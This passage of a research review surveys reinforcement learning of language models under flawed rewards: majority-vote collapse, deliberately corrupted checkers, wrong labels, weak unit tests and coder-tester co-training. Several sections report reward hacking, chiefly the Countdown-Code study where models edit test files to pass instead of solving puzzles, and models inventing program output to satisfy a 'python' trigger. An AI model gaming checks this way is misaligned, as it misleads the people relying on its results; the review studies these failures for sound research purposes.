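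He et al. also compared model families when the majority vote set the rewards. They tracked the share of individual rewards that matched the answer key, which falls to nearly zero when all samples give the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B reached that point by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. The share stayed above 80% throughout for a 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so larger size did not protect against collapse.

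Models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training with gold rewards, which are based on an answer key. This comparison covered seven models, which collapsed after 14 to 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up the collapse. He and colleagues suggest using such a run to choose a base model, since it needs little compute and no labels. However, seven models from three families are a small sample, and the pattern may partly reflect the difference between Qwen and Llama.

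Rahman and colleagues showed that a model's earlier training can affect whether reinforcement learning on votes improves it. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B improved when trained on votes after they had fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help. The largest gains came from training the model first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on the written reasoning. The failures of Llama models without this earlier training therefore seem to come from what they had learned, not from their design. The fix needs a large supply of correct outside reasoning, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer.

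### Problems lost behind a steady average

Average accuracy can stay level while a model loses the ability to solve many problems. Suppose it answers one problem correctly 60% of the time and two others 20% of the time, and a wrong answer wins the majority vote on those two. If training makes the model always give the winning answer, its success rates become 100%, 0% and 0%. The average is 33% before and after, but the model can no longer solve two of the three problems.

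*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports this pattern in majority-vote training, based on tracking three models' accuracy on individual problems from four sets of competition problems. In most combinations of model and problem set, the model had got worse at far more problems than it had newly learned by the end of training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on 54% of the MATH-500 problems and never recovered it, while its average accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. Qwen3-4B largely avoided this because it already solved 74.4% of the problems reliably, and the vote reinforced correct answers on those.

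When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, the model learned to solve some problems that its initial majority vote had got wrong, perhaps because similar problems had taught it the method. It also started to fail some problems that its initial majority vote had got right. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to repeated training on wrong majority answers. Some would probably occur with ground-truth rewards too, since those rewards also made rare correct answers disappear in Chen and colleagues' runs.

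### Loops that write their own problems

All these runs use problems that people wrote. R-Zero, a method from 2025, removes that input too by training two models against each other. A challenger writes problems, and a solver answers them and trains on its own majority vote. He and colleagues write that the challenger earns the most when the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the problems from being too easy or too hard, and that it loses reward for repeating itself.

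The same reward steers the challenger towards problems on which the vote is unreliable, because majority answers are more often wrong when fewer samples agree. As the solver improves, the challenger has to write harder problems to keep the solver's answers split, so the share of correct labels could fall from round to round. The labels are also hard to check because a newly written problem has no answer key and may not have a definite answer.

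*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a related loop. Over three rounds, the model's samples agreed more often and a growing share of its labels were correct, even though the problems it selected became harder. But this loop starts from some problems with known answers and then labels an existing collection. It has no challenger searching for questions that divide the model's votes, so the result provides little evidence about label accuracy in R-Zero.

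Later self-play loops differ in how long they keep improving. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses no outside data to train a model that reads images. Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop to train models that search for information. Most of the gains came early, and further rounds added little or nothing. Neither result rules out a later decline, since Shafayat and colleagues' model also improved for hundreds of steps before it collapsed.

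Other successors to R-Zero reintroduce information from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the challenger and solver roles but shows the challenger a few human-written problems as examples. It also mixes human problems into the solver's training and selects those of medium difficulty. Absolute Zero, a baseline in the same paper, sets programming tasks and runs the code to check the answers, so the solver can't earn a reward just by agreeing with itself.

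## Training experiments with deliberately planted errors

A training run with a real checker rarely shows how much harm the checker's mistakes did, because nobody knows which solutions it misjudged. Researchers therefore choose a task with a nearly perfect checker, such as arithmetic, and corrupt the checker on purpose. The model trains on the corrupted reward, while the original checker measures how many of the model's solutions are correct. Researchers can then change one kind of error and keep everything else the same. In these experiments, a solution is wrong if its final answer is wrong or, for a program, if it fails the original unit tests.

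### Random flips

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards on randomly chosen questions, so that every correct solution to those questions got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Training failed only when 50% were flipped, because the reward then carries no information about correctness.

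Rad and colleagues' theory predicts the direction of this result, because Youden's index is still positive (0.2) when 40% of rewards are flipped. It also predicts much slower learning, yet the model improved quickly. One likely reason is that most of the gain needed little information about correctness. A score of 5% greatly understates this model's ability. In the majority-vote comparison described earlier, it averaged 33.2% on MATH-500 and two harder sets before training, so much of the improvement here was probably in how it presented its answers.

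In another experiment that supports this, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of about 40 phrases such as "we know that", with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, less than two points below the run with 40% flips. It later declined because the model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space for a final answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training, and that reinforcement learning mainly brought the ability out. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B at 30% flips, mentioned earlier, comes from the same experiments, and they attribute it to that model's weaker reasoning.

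Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on MBPP, the set of short Python tasks. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Qwen3-8B scored 0.890 on validation tasks after training with correct test results. Flipping all the results for a random 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, and doing so for 30% lowered it by about two. These estimates are imprecise. There were only 90 validation tasks, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

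The damage depended on how the flips were arranged. GRPO compares solutions only within a group, so flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage. Flipping 20% of groups therefore leaves 60% of the correct training signal on average, the same share as with randomly flipped labels. If all eight solutions in a group fail, flipping the group has no effect because the rewards are still equal. But if each solution's reward is flipped separately at a rate of 10%, a group of eight failed solutions has a 57% chance of at least one being rewarded, and GRPO then reinforces it at the expense of the others.

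Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.900 without flips, 0.891 with 10% of groups flipped, and 0.864 with 10% of solutions flipped separately. Lv and colleagues had expected separate flips to do less harm than group flips. But the comparison includes only two runs with separate flips.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it predicted a pass. Each judge was used in only one run, so the cause of the decline is uncertain.

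Random flips can't produce the same kind of failure, because Plesner and colleagues redrew them each time a task came up. No faulty program earned a reward reliably enough for the model to learn it. The researchers note that their planted errors don't represent a checker's persistent blind spots, so the claim in their title doesn't extend to most real checkers.

### Errors that follow a rule

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues, tests persistent errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four solutions to each of 64 new problems at every step. They set the difficulty so that both models started near 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. They distinguish three ways in which training can fall short of a run with a perfect checker:

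- **Delay:** true accuracy lags behind but eventually reaches a similar level.
- **Plateau:** true accuracy rises, then stalls at a lower level.
- **Collapse:** true accuracy eventually falls, often to nearly zero.

The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
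| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any solution containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic rejections did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and training still worked, though slowly. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

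Accepting wrong answers systematically was much more harmful. When the checker accepted answers within a margin of the true value, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. All four solutions to a problem then usually got the same reward, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted wrong answers by limiting it to those above the true value, or to those below it. Final accuracy was lower than with the full margin, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided margin pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

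### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

The "Certainly" and "python" checkers applied the same rule to different words. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then usually did the sum correctly. Training stalled once every solution contained the word, but it had done little to discourage correct arithmetic. With "python", rewarding the word also reinforced a bad method that came with it. The model learned to write a Python program and then invent its output, because it couldn't run code. In one example, it gave −33.0534 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

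To measure this association, Egashira and colleagues average over the sampled solutions that contain a trigger $t$ and call the result its conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A^*(y) \;\big|\; t \text{ appears in } y\,\big].$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give solution $y$. If two of four solutions are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. A phrase that appears only in the two correct solutions has a conditional advantage of +1, and a phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong solution has a conditional advantage of 0.

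They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how common the phrase was before training, as these four cases show:

| Trigger phrase | Share of solutions before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
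| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The trigger phrases "Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but only the more common one led the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. When a trigger that tends to accompany wrong answers is rare, correct solutions earn most of the rewards and displace it, but a common one can earn enough rewards to spread before that happens.

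The trigger must also work reliably to cause permanent collapse. When the checker accepted "python" solutions only 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but didn't collapse permanently. At 50%, the model ignored the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker, because a correct solution always passed and the trigger worked only half the time.

An error rate measured before training would therefore be a poor guide to whether a run will collapse. The false-positive rate depends on how often the original model writes the trigger, and it can start very low in a run that later collapses. The same checker was harmless for another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training and so learned as if the checker were perfect.

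### Occasional access to a perfect checker

A perfect check is often possible but expensive, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would be enough. When they used the perfect checker at every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was mostly just delayed. This only slowed the collapse caused by "python", but using the perfect checker at every second step prevented it.

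Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker accepted nearly everything, so the models learned almost nothing from its steps and learned mainly from the steps with the perfect checker. Using the perfect checker for some steps protects accuracy, but it doesn't remove the habit that the flawed checker rewards.

### Labels taken from a model's own mistakes

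A trigger word is an easy error to control, but it doesn't much resemble confirmation bias, because the researchers, rather than the model, supply the error. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues came closer by having Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer a large set of mathematics problems and using its wrong answers as the answer key for training. Zhu and Kang (2026) report in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this model's accuracy on MATH-500 ended within 5% of that of a model trained on correct labels.

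Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the comparison program failed to recognize an equivalent answer. Zhu and Kang then used language models and manual checks to clean the whole set, removing 16.4% of it and leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

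The model trained on the cleaned set scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC than a model trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its pass@k was slightly higher than the original model's for a single attempt but up to 6.1 points lower for more attempts. It became a little more reliable but lost some of its rarer correct answers, as in the theory of loops with a majority vote.

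The average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model already tended to make these mistakes. Its output also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", although their labels stayed fixed. In a real loop, the model's later mistakes could also become labels, so the damage might keep growing.

Performance fell further as the share of wrong labels rose, by an average of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. At 50%, none of five modified training algorithms recovered the lost performance, even though one was given the true error rates. That algorithm is designed for random errors, but the planted errors followed the model's preferences.

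Zhu and Kang found similar drops in performance from errors that people had made. They corrected the sample of 600 database-query questions mentioned earlier, in which 62% of the answers were wrong. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected answers than after training on the originals. Experiments with planted errors therefore don't seem to exaggerate the harm from bad labels, at least on this task.

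### Wrong labels that the model can and can't reach

A wrong label can reinforce a mistake only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. In one version, they replaced some labels with text the model would almost never produce. In the other, they replaced some labels during training with wrong answers the model had just given. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six sets of mathematics problems.

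| Share of wrong labels | Answers the model doesn't give | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When 90% of the labels were wrong, training on labels that matched the model's own mistakes left it worse than before training, while wrong labels the model could not reach mostly wasted the problems they were attached to. When 50% were wrong, the difference between the two kinds of label was too small to mean much. Training on the majority vote alone, without an answer key, reached 36.9%, so a half-wrong key helped no more than having no key.

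Yang and colleagues also tracked the model's most common answers to the training problems. When half the labels were wrong, the accuracy of these answers at first rose about as fast on the wrongly labelled problems as on the others. Training on the correct labels apparently improved skills that both groups of problems required, which is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' account of errors cancelling across a batch. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind.

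Yang and colleagues used the early improvement to repair the labels. They replaced a label with the model's majority answer when that answer had been consistent and was becoming more common. When half the labels had been replaced with the model's own mistakes, this method raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. An internal signal can therefore help correct a bad answer key if the key contains enough correct answers to improve the model first.

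### Gains from meaningless rewards

*Spurious Rewards* reports that random rewards, which use no labels, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is puzzling because, in the simple theory, a reward that ignores correctness should have no systematic effect. The gains were small or absent for Llama and OLMo2 models, and they largely vanished on AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen model.

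Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, which GRPO uses to limit changes in a token's probability. If the objective stops rewarding growth beyond 1.2 times the old probability, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Random rewards may therefore reinforce outputs that were already likely. For this model, those included reasoning in the style of computer code, which tended to give correct answers.

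Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains its results. Its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen's training data, and it argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. But the documented contamination concerns test sets such as MATH-500, so using clean training problems doesn't rule out contamination as an explanation.

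*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the gains are not peculiar to Qwen. Its training data consisted of random tokens preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and coin tosses decided the rewards. An OLMo-2 model's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems that it had not trained on. Removing the instruction gave a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training data contained no problems to memorize, so the instruction must have brought out habits that the models already had.

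Contamination may still inflate particular scores, and the role of clipping is unsettled. Either way, improvement over the original model is weak evidence that the model learned anything about correctness from a corrupted reward. A better comparison is with a model trained on random rewards or on format alone. By this comparison, the model learned nothing useful from Zhu and Kang's wrong labels.

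### Reconciling the results

Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerates a fairly unreliable checker, whereas Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels do serious damage. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two groups planted different sorts of mistakes. Random flips don't reliably reward any particular wrong answer. When labels are taken from a model's mistakes, one wrong answer to each problem is reliably rewarded, but that answer differs from problem to problem. The effects can partly cancel across a batch, which may be why Zhu and Kang saw accuracy fall gradually rather than collapse. A trigger such as "python" is rewarded on every problem, so the updates that favour it add up.

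The percentages of flipped questions and wrong labels aren't comparable either. Flipping a question rewards every wrong solution and penalizes every correct one, whereas a wrong label rewards a single wrong answer and the checker still rejects every other wrong answer. This is why flipping half the questions destroys the signal completely, while training with half the labels wrong still produces a useful model.

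Toy tasks show what a particular flaw would do, but not how often real checkers have such flaws or how easily models find them. Egashira and colleagues chose three-word triggers that already appeared in 5% to 15% of solutions, so their experiment provides little evidence about exploits that a model might discover only after thousands of steps. Real checkers also have several flaws at once, and these can interact. When the checker rejected answers in English but otherwise accepted any solution containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using the word, so its training was only delayed. OLMo's training collapsed under the same rules.

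## Training on weak or model-written unit tests

Researchers chose the flaw in the experiments with planted errors, but the gaps in real test suites are accidental, and many affect only one task, such as the missing test at exactly 50 dollars in the free-delivery example. A model trained on such tests might learn to write programs that exploit the gaps, or it might keep making its old mistakes. In 2026, Zhang ran an experiment suggested by Rajan's audit to find out, training on the flawed tests and on better ones with the same amount of computing and comparing the results.

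### The same tasks with two sets of tests

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One version of the training rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the much larger EvalPlus set. Each version ran for 400 steps with the same five random seeds. Zhang then evaluated all the models on 292 other short Python tasks, using the EvalPlus tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for judging it before collecting the data.

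The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than those trained on the extended tests, but scored 0.20 points lower on the new tasks (90% interval: 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower). Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap of less than 1.5 points, and the whole interval falls within that limit. The extra reward was therefore mostly inflation, with little visible effect on ability.

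The small gap is less reassuring because both versions gained only 1.6 to 2.9 points on new tasks over the untrained model. The data are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.75 points, or a quarter to almost half of that gain. Zhang's experiment rules out a large absolute loss from the weak tests, but they may still have removed a substantial part of the gain from training.

About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extended tests. Zhang inspected these 2,821 programs in the audit described earlier and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The share was 68.84% in an early version of the audit and fell as Zhang excluded more failures caused by faults in the extended tests. These figures imply that at least 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong.

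Zhang could use the earlier audit of the untrained model's programs to predict which tasks would produce these suspect programs. The audit had flagged 77 of the training tasks because some programs passed only the original tests. During training, suspect programs made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on these tasks, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of the suspect programs came from 18 tasks, so a developer could remove much of the problem by repairing a few test suites.

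### Why this looks like selection

Suspect programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise, so the model doesn't appear to have learned to exploit gaps in the tests. It didn't settle on a particular trick either. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

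The best evidence comes from new programs that Zhang sampled from the models before training, keeping those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. On 9 of 11 tasks with persistent leaks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the suspect programs written during training. The models were already making these mistakes, and training rewarded them because they passed the weak tests. Zhang calls this selection, as opposed to learned exploitation.

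GRPO scores each program relative to the others in its group, which explains part of the result. As in the earlier blind-spot calculation, a wrong program that passes the tests earns no more than a correct one, so the update doesn't favour it over correct programs in the group.

But in 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, the extended tests rejected every passing program, so all the positive reinforcement went to incorrect programs. Zhang detected no increase in such groups during training, although this reinforcement might be expected to make them more common. Perhaps the mistakes on different tasks had too little in common for the updates to add up, as in Wilson and colleagues' account of errors that cancel across a batch.

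### Two more models and longer runs

Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek coding model and a general-purpose Llama model. In the table, "suspect" again means that a program passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

| | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect programs confirmed as wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Rank correlation between the audit before training and suspect programs during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
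| Extra share of suspect programs on flagged tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Trend in the suspect share over 400 steps | None detected | Slight decline | None detected |

The Llama figure for wrong programs is the least reliable, because Zhang examined that model's failures less thoroughly. All three models received rewards for wrong programs, but the proportion of such rewards did not rise for any of them during training.

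Since 400 steps might be too few for exploitation to develop, Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each version. The share of groups in which only suspect programs passed did not clearly grow. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to make this result informative, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

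Zhang also looked at 47 of the new tasks whose original tests were weak. On these, the Qwen models trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than the others, which could indicate real harm. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the DeepSeek model scored 1.39 points higher when trained on the original tests. Zhang treats the comparison as exploratory, and it is weak evidence either way.

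Model size is the main limit on the conclusion. A model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to discover an exploit that a larger one would find, and 800 steps on the same 250 tasks give it few chances. The tasks are also short functions, whereas a larger project offers more ways to pass the tests without doing the work, some of which may apply to many tasks at once. The "python" trigger in the arithmetic experiments ruined training because it worked on every problem, and MBPP seems to have offered these models no trick that general.

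### A small leak that grew

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a Countdown number puzzle as a small programming project with a solution file and a test file. The model can edit both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the project to make the test pass. The training reward depends on the test and on formatting. The researchers separately check whether the model solved the original puzzle.

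They first trained eight instruction-tuned models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. For a second experiment, they had a stronger model, o4-mini, write about 16,000 example solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is the usual way to filter such data. In some of these, o4-mini had failed to solve the puzzle and had tampered with the project instead, without being asked to. These examples made up 1.2% of the training set, or fewer than 200.

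Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the six honest models on this set and then repeated the reinforcement learning. At first, the models still almost never cheated. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, later cheated in most of their attempts, peaking at 80% to 90% during training, and solved fewer puzzles honestly. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. Rare cheating therefore doesn't always become common, and it is unclear why the models differed.

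A control run links the cheating to the contaminated examples. When the researchers removed those examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model almost never cheated in the reinforcement learning that followed, and its success rate on the puzzles settled at about 78%. They also tested three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, varying the contamination rate from 5% to 20%. Cheating started earlier at higher rates. In one model, cheating eventually reached about the same high level at every rate, while in the other two it ended lower at the lowest rate.

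GRPO can quickly make a rare behaviour common. Suppose a model cheats in 1.2% of its samples and draws eight samples per problem. About 9% of groups then contain at least one cheating sample. If no other sample in the group solves the puzzle, training reinforces only the cheating, and the same trick will work on the next puzzle. Here too, training selects a behaviour the model already had, so the errors Zhang found before training may not stay rare. Their spread seems to depend more on whether one behaviour is rewarded across many problems and is easier than the real task. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that whether a model can exploit an error affects training more than how often the error occurs.

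The habit also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few tests and used another language model to flag solutions written to fit those tests instead of solving the task. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the flagged share of solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both stages of training. The flags agreed only moderately to substantially with human judgments, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors would not easily explain such a large increase.

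### Training the tester along with the coder

To address weak tests, several projects train a model to write better ones while it learns to program. But the program and the test may contain the same mistake. Preventing this requires an anchor, which is something the model can't change that ties the tests to the task.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, which uses one model to write both programs and unit tests. For each training problem, the model writes 16 of each, and the system runs every program on every test. Wang, Yang and colleagues emphasize that CURE needs no correct reference programs, but it does need trusted unit tests, and a program's reward depends only on how many of those it passes. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) uses CURE to illustrate that a method without reference programs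 may still rely on reference supervision.

The trusted tests also sort the programs into correct and wrong ones, which lets the system reward the model's own tests. A new test that accepts every correct program gets one point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects even one correct program loses one point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts those 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong programs gets 7 points. A test that accepts everything gets no points, and a test that rejects a correct program while accepting 4 wrong ones loses 4 points.

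This rule comes from an analysis of how to choose among programs by counting the tests they pass. Let $p_u$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that it passes a wrong test. If correct programs pass all correct tests and fail all wrong ones, a correct program's average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

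$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

With enough independent tests, the correct program wins if $\mu$ is positive and loses if it is negative. Suppose 40% of the tests are correct and a wrong program passes half of the correct ones. Then $\mu = 0.2 - 0.6\,p_{00}$, which is positive only if the wrong program passes fewer than a third of the wrong tests. A shared misreading of the problem raises $p_{00}$ because the wrong tests expect the wrong program's output. When $\mu$ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win, just as drawing more samples makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong when the most likely answer is wrong.

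CURE raised the accuracy of the tests written by two Qwen2.5 models by 37.8 points on average and the accuracy of their programs by 5.3 points. Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward for tests, which depended only on whether all correct programs passed. After 100 training steps with this reward, wrong programs passed 14.7% of wrong tests and 42.2% of correct tests, compared with 9.1% and 36.5% under CURE's full reward. Even when training uses trusted tests, a reward that ignores wrong programs yields more permissive tests.

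They then used a trained 4-billion-parameter model to write all the tests for another model's reinforcement learning. Over 150 steps, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. They describe this as label-free training, but the test writer was itself trained using trusted tests and was a different model from the one in training. The result shows that a good tester can replace human tests for a while, but not that a coder and a tester could improve together without any external check.

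*Code-A1*, a later method by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), uses separate models to write programs and tests. The coder earns rewards for passing tests, and the tester earns them for writing valid tests that the coder fails. The tester may read the program before writing tests for it. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that this would be unsafe with a single model, which could write trivial tests for its own programs and collect the reward for passing them. The external check is a correct reference program for each problem. The system runs every test on this program, discards unusable tests and corrects any wrong expected output.

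Code-A1's gains over ordinary training were small. Averaged over three benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter coder scored 56.95% with Code-A1, 56.23% with a fixed set of supplied tests and 55.88% when one model wrote both the programs and the tests. At 7 billion parameters, the three methods were within 0.4 points of one another. Code-A1 can still close gaps in the supplied tests. In one example, a program for finding three numbers that sum to zero passed those tests but mishandled repeated values, and the tester eventually learned to write inputs full of repeats.

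When Wang, Yan and colleagues rewarded the tester for writing valid tests but not for making them difficult, it drifted towards trivial tests and the coder's rewards became inflated. A reference program can ensure that a test's expected output is right, but not that the test checks anything difficult.

### Tests without an anchor

*ZeroCoder* (2026) trains a coder and a tester without trusted programs or tests, using only the results of running the coder's programs against the tester's tests. The method has to work around problems that trusted programs or tests would reduce. Tasks that are too easy or too hard give uninformative rewards, the tester's early tests barely distinguish good programs from bad ones, and the procedure for selecting programs can drift as both models change.

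It is easier to see how a wrong program and a wrong test come to agree in systems that revise programs without training the model. *CoSPlay* (2026) describes an array problem where a generated test has a valid input but the wrong expected output. A faulty program passes the test and a correct one fails it. CoSPlay looks for tests that only a few programs pass and has the model rewrite them, using the passing program as an example of what to avoid. This could break up an accidental agreement, but it seems less likely to help when most of the programs misread the problem the same way, because the faulty test would then have a high pass rate and look trustworthy.

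*BACE* (2026) describes how such agreement can reinforce errors. Faulty tests lower the scores of correct programs, the system revises those programs to fit the tests, and the whole population moves away from the original task. With one model, an earlier method that relies on generated tests solved 52.1% of problems, while the model solved 57.5% by writing a program directly. For a wrong program to succeed in BACE, it has to pass a set of anchor tests as well as generated tests that the system has rated as reliable. The method still assumes that correct programs and tests agree with each other more easily than wrong ones do, because there are many ways to be wrong. As with majority voting, that assumption fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

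None of these sources establishes what happens when a coder and a tester train each other for thousands of steps without an external check. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) notes that a model's tests can miss the same things the model does, and recommends checking their verdicts against official ones, not just measuring the programs' final accuracy.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own training tasks, each built around a small program and an input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the model doesn't have to supply the expected result itself. The model then has to work out one missing piece: the output, an input that gives a certain output, or a program that fits a description and half of a set of input-output examples. When the model writes a program, Python also checks it on the examples the model hasn't seen.

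Running the code in Python provides the external check, and for two of the three kinds of task it leaves almost no room for a wrong label. Suppose the model writes the faulty delivery function, which refuses free delivery on an order of exactly 50 dollars. If the question is what the function returns for 50, "false" is the right answer regardless of what the function was meant to do, because the task has no separate specification for it to violate.

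When the task is to write a program from a description, hidden examples can again fail correct solutions or pass faulty ones. The model also writes the description, and the system doesn't check that it matches the program. Suppose the description promises free delivery from 50 dollars, but the program charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50. If the hidden examples include such an order, a solver that follows the description fails. If they don't, a solution that follows the description and one that repeats the program's error both pass.

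In Absolute Zero, the model also earns a reward for setting tasks. The reward is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail, so a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875. In R-Zero, the reward for difficult questions pushed the challenger towards questions where the majority vote was unreliable. Absolute Zero can reward difficulty without that side effect because Python's answers don't become less reliable as tasks get harder.

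Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B gained only about three points on each. The training included no mathematics problems, which suggests that much of Qwen's large gain in mathematics came from ability it already had, as in the experiments with random rewards. The programming gains are smaller but harder to explain that way.

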